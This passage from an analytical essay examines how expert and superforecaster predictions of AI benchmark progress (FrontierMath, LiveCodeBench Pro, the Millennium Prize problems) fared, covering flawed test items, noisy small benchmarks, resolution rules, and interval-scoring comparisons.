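Flawed problems can make a benchmark understate a model's ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a misstated public problem that several models had solved correctly as written, though the answer on file was for a different version. A model that solved every sound problem in the original Tiers 1–3 but got no credit for the flawed ones would score 172 out of 300, or 57%. The maximum possible score was probably higher, because some errors may not have affected the answer.

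The scores from the first half of 2026 are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the original test, and Tech Jack Solutions lists 52% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. If GPT-5.5 Pro got no credit on flawed problems, it was already solving about 91% of the sound ones. On that assumption, most of the jump from 52% to 94% came from repairing the test, and AI had for some time been improving faster than the published scores suggested.

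The scores are also harder to interpret because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changed the problems, the Forecasting Research Institute would commission a test on the dataset as it stood in April 2025, or resolve the question with outside experts if that wasn't possible. The answer under these rules for the end of 2027 could therefore be in the 50s or 60s, close to the experts' median of 55%. Their median for 2030 was 75%, which might be unreachable on the original test however good AI becomes.

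That would be a lucky hit. In the rationales that Murphy and colleagues summarise, panelists discuss training data, reasoning models and company incentives, but don't predict that two-fifths of the problems would prove defective. If the forecast is judged as one of mathematical ability, its main fault was the central estimate, which assumed a sharp slowdown. Its intervals were also too narrow, leaving little room for the existing trend to continue. For forecasting a published number, the weak part was the question. Asking separately for the share of problems with errors would have helped, because panelists could then have said how much of their uncertainty was about the test.

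### LiveCodeBench Pro: fifteen problems and a moving record

LEAP's fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the forecast for 2026 was too low.

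Todd forecast 23% and reports a best score of 53% at the end of 2025. The two reported results may come from different models or problem sets, since the benchmark adds new problems over time.

The published summary gives no quartiles for this question, so we don't know how wide the forecasts were. If the median expert was as uncertain, in logits, as the median expert on FrontierMath in 2027, then 33% would be an ordinary surprise, at about the 87th percentile, and 53% would be a serious one, at about the 97th.

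A reader's comment under the institute's article points to a weakness in the measurement, since the hard set had only 15 problems and each is worth 6.7 percentage points. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. When LEAP asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved five.

Scores on so few problems are noisy. If a model's true success rate were 14%, its score would have a standard error of about 9 points. LEAP also asked for the best score, which is more likely than a typical score to be inflated by luck. Suppose ten models each had a 15% chance of solving any given problem, and their results were independent. Each model would have about a 6% chance of solving five or more out of 15, but there would be about a 47% chance that at least one of them did. Real models tend to succeed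 on the same problems, which makes the effect smaller.

So even a forecaster who was right about ability should have expected a record well above 14%. The central forecast was too low however the result is interpreted, but relying on a single noisy test made the miss look larger than the evidence about ability supports. Pooling could have helped more here than on FrontierMath because the panel was badly split, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. Asking for the number of problems solved instead of a percentage would have made it hard to overlook how coarse the scale was.

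### The Millennium Prize problems: what counts as solved?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered \$1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Todd reports that AI solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

LEAP's second survey had asked for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered that survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues give the experts' probabilities:

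| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Top tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% |

If the question were only when AI would find a solution, September 2026 would be very early. Spreading the median expert's 10% probability evenly over the months to the end of 2027 gives about a 4% to 5% chance of a solution by that September.

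The question, however, resolves "yes" only on credible reports from the Clay institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, had found a solution. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that the Clay institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

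On this reading, a solution from September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no". Todd calls a personal forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", yet it could earn a good score. The forecasts for 2030 could still resolve either way. The Poincaré conjecture took more than seven years from publication to prize, and the same delay would put the Navier–Stokes prize in late 2033.

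A yes/no forecast has no interval to widen, so the closest equivalent is to average the experts' probabilities instead of taking the median. Filling in values between the published percentiles gives an average of roughly 30% for 2030, compared with a median of 20%. On the quadratic score, where lower is better, using the average improves the result from 0.64 to 0.49 if the answer is "yes" and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.09 if the answer is "no". For 2027, the average is about 16% and would probably score worse than the median, because the optimists' views about AI hardly matter when the two-year rule decides the answer.

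Sharing information might have helped more than averaging forecasts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that a solution to one of the problems might be a year or 18 months away, and press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland gave this statement a lot of weight and was surprised that other panelists' forecasts were so much lower. Some of them may not have heard it, though the fine print could also explain their low forecasts. In an IDEA-style discussion, everyone would have learned of both the statement and the two-year rule, which might have lowered the forecasts for 2027 and raised those for 2030.

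Other surveys asked about a different event altogether:

| Question | What counts | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a problem or gives substantial help, and the Clay institute reports a solution | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 2024 | An AI works independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI can solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 |

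Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had only 17 forecasters by mid-2026. They gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of no success until after January 2070. This wide forecast may still prove accurate, since peer review and the independence requirement could both delay a "yes" resolution.

The AI Impacts survey is harder to defend. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and Todd reports a median forecast of about 2054. The survey asked when the milestone would become feasible, so the Clay institute's waiting period doesn't explain the late date. The outcome came less than two years after the survey, while the median forecast was almost 30 years away.

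The main fault was a median nearly three decades too late, rather than too little probability on early dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the time to a 50% chance was four times the time to a 10% chance. The 10% point would then fall in about 2032, and a gamma curve through both points gives roughly a 1% chance of success by September 2026. A heavier tail could raise that to a few per cent, but it would not correct the median. LEAP's experts, who answered nine months later under a stricter rule, gave a 60% chance by 2040. The wording of their question explains most of their apparent miss on the near dates, and it would be premature to call their 20% for 2030 a failure of calibration.

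### What wider intervals would have cost

Doubling every interval would have made the FrontierMath result less surprising, but a forecaster who adopts that rule has to apply it to every benchmark. Epoch AI's results from the AI Digest survey show that this would have made the intervals wider than necessary where the forecasts were mostly accurate. This comparison excludes RE-Bench because its scores aren't percentages.

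Each median forecast in the table has a stand-in 80% interval, as wide in logits as the LEAP median expert's interval for the end of 2025. These intervals contain three of the four outcomes, close to the coverage of the survey's real intervals. The last two columns give interval scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Outcome | Interval | Doubled interval | Score | Score if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
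| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 77% to 94% | 60% to 97% | 17 | 38 |
| Cybench | 82% | 42% to 78% | 25% to 89% | 72 | 64 |
| OSWorld | 72.6% | 40% to 77% | 23% to 88% | 37 | 65 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40.7% | 23% to 60% | 12% to 77% | 37 | 65 |
| LEAP on FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 94% so far | 26% to 81% | 9% to 94% | 183 | 86 |

Doubling the intervals worsens the average score on the four AI Digest forecasts from 41 to 58 (lower is better), even though the Cybench result then falls inside its interval. On the LEAP forecast, doubling improves the score by 97 points. Doubling would improve the overall average if surprises as large as the one on FrontierMath made up more than about 15% of forecasts. AI benchmarks might produce them that often, but one case among a handful of correlated forecasts can't establish the rate. If LEAP instead resolves its question on the original, flawed test at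 around 55%, the doubled interval will score 85, compared with 56 for the undoubled one.

At least in hindsight, moving the centre of the intervals improves the forecasts far more than widening them. The next table gives scores for four 80% intervals for FrontierMath. The trend forecast uses the trend line through July 2025, and its interval is as wide, in logits, as the median expert's. The last row treats the trend as a second expert and combines the two forecasts in a linear pool with equal weights. The figures for September 2026 use the interpolated expert forecast.

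| Forecast | Score at the end of 2025 | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 33 | 356 |
| Median expert, doubled width | 61 | 198 |
| Trend | 60 | 8 |
| Linear pool of expert and trend | 53 | 73 |

The trend scores best by a wide margin over the two target dates, but only if the forecaster happened to date the 19% to July. With the April date, its score at the end of 2025 is 477, worse than anything in the table. The pool depends much less on this choice. With the April date it scores about 75 at both target dates, because its interval stretches from the experts' low forecasts to the trend's high ones and contains the outcome each time. It would also have put the chance of a benchmark result of 94% or more by September 2026 at about 38% with the July date and about 50% with the April one. The pool's intervals are very wide, from 25% to 98% in September 2026 with the July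 date, but in mid-2025 nobody had good evidence for ruling out either end.
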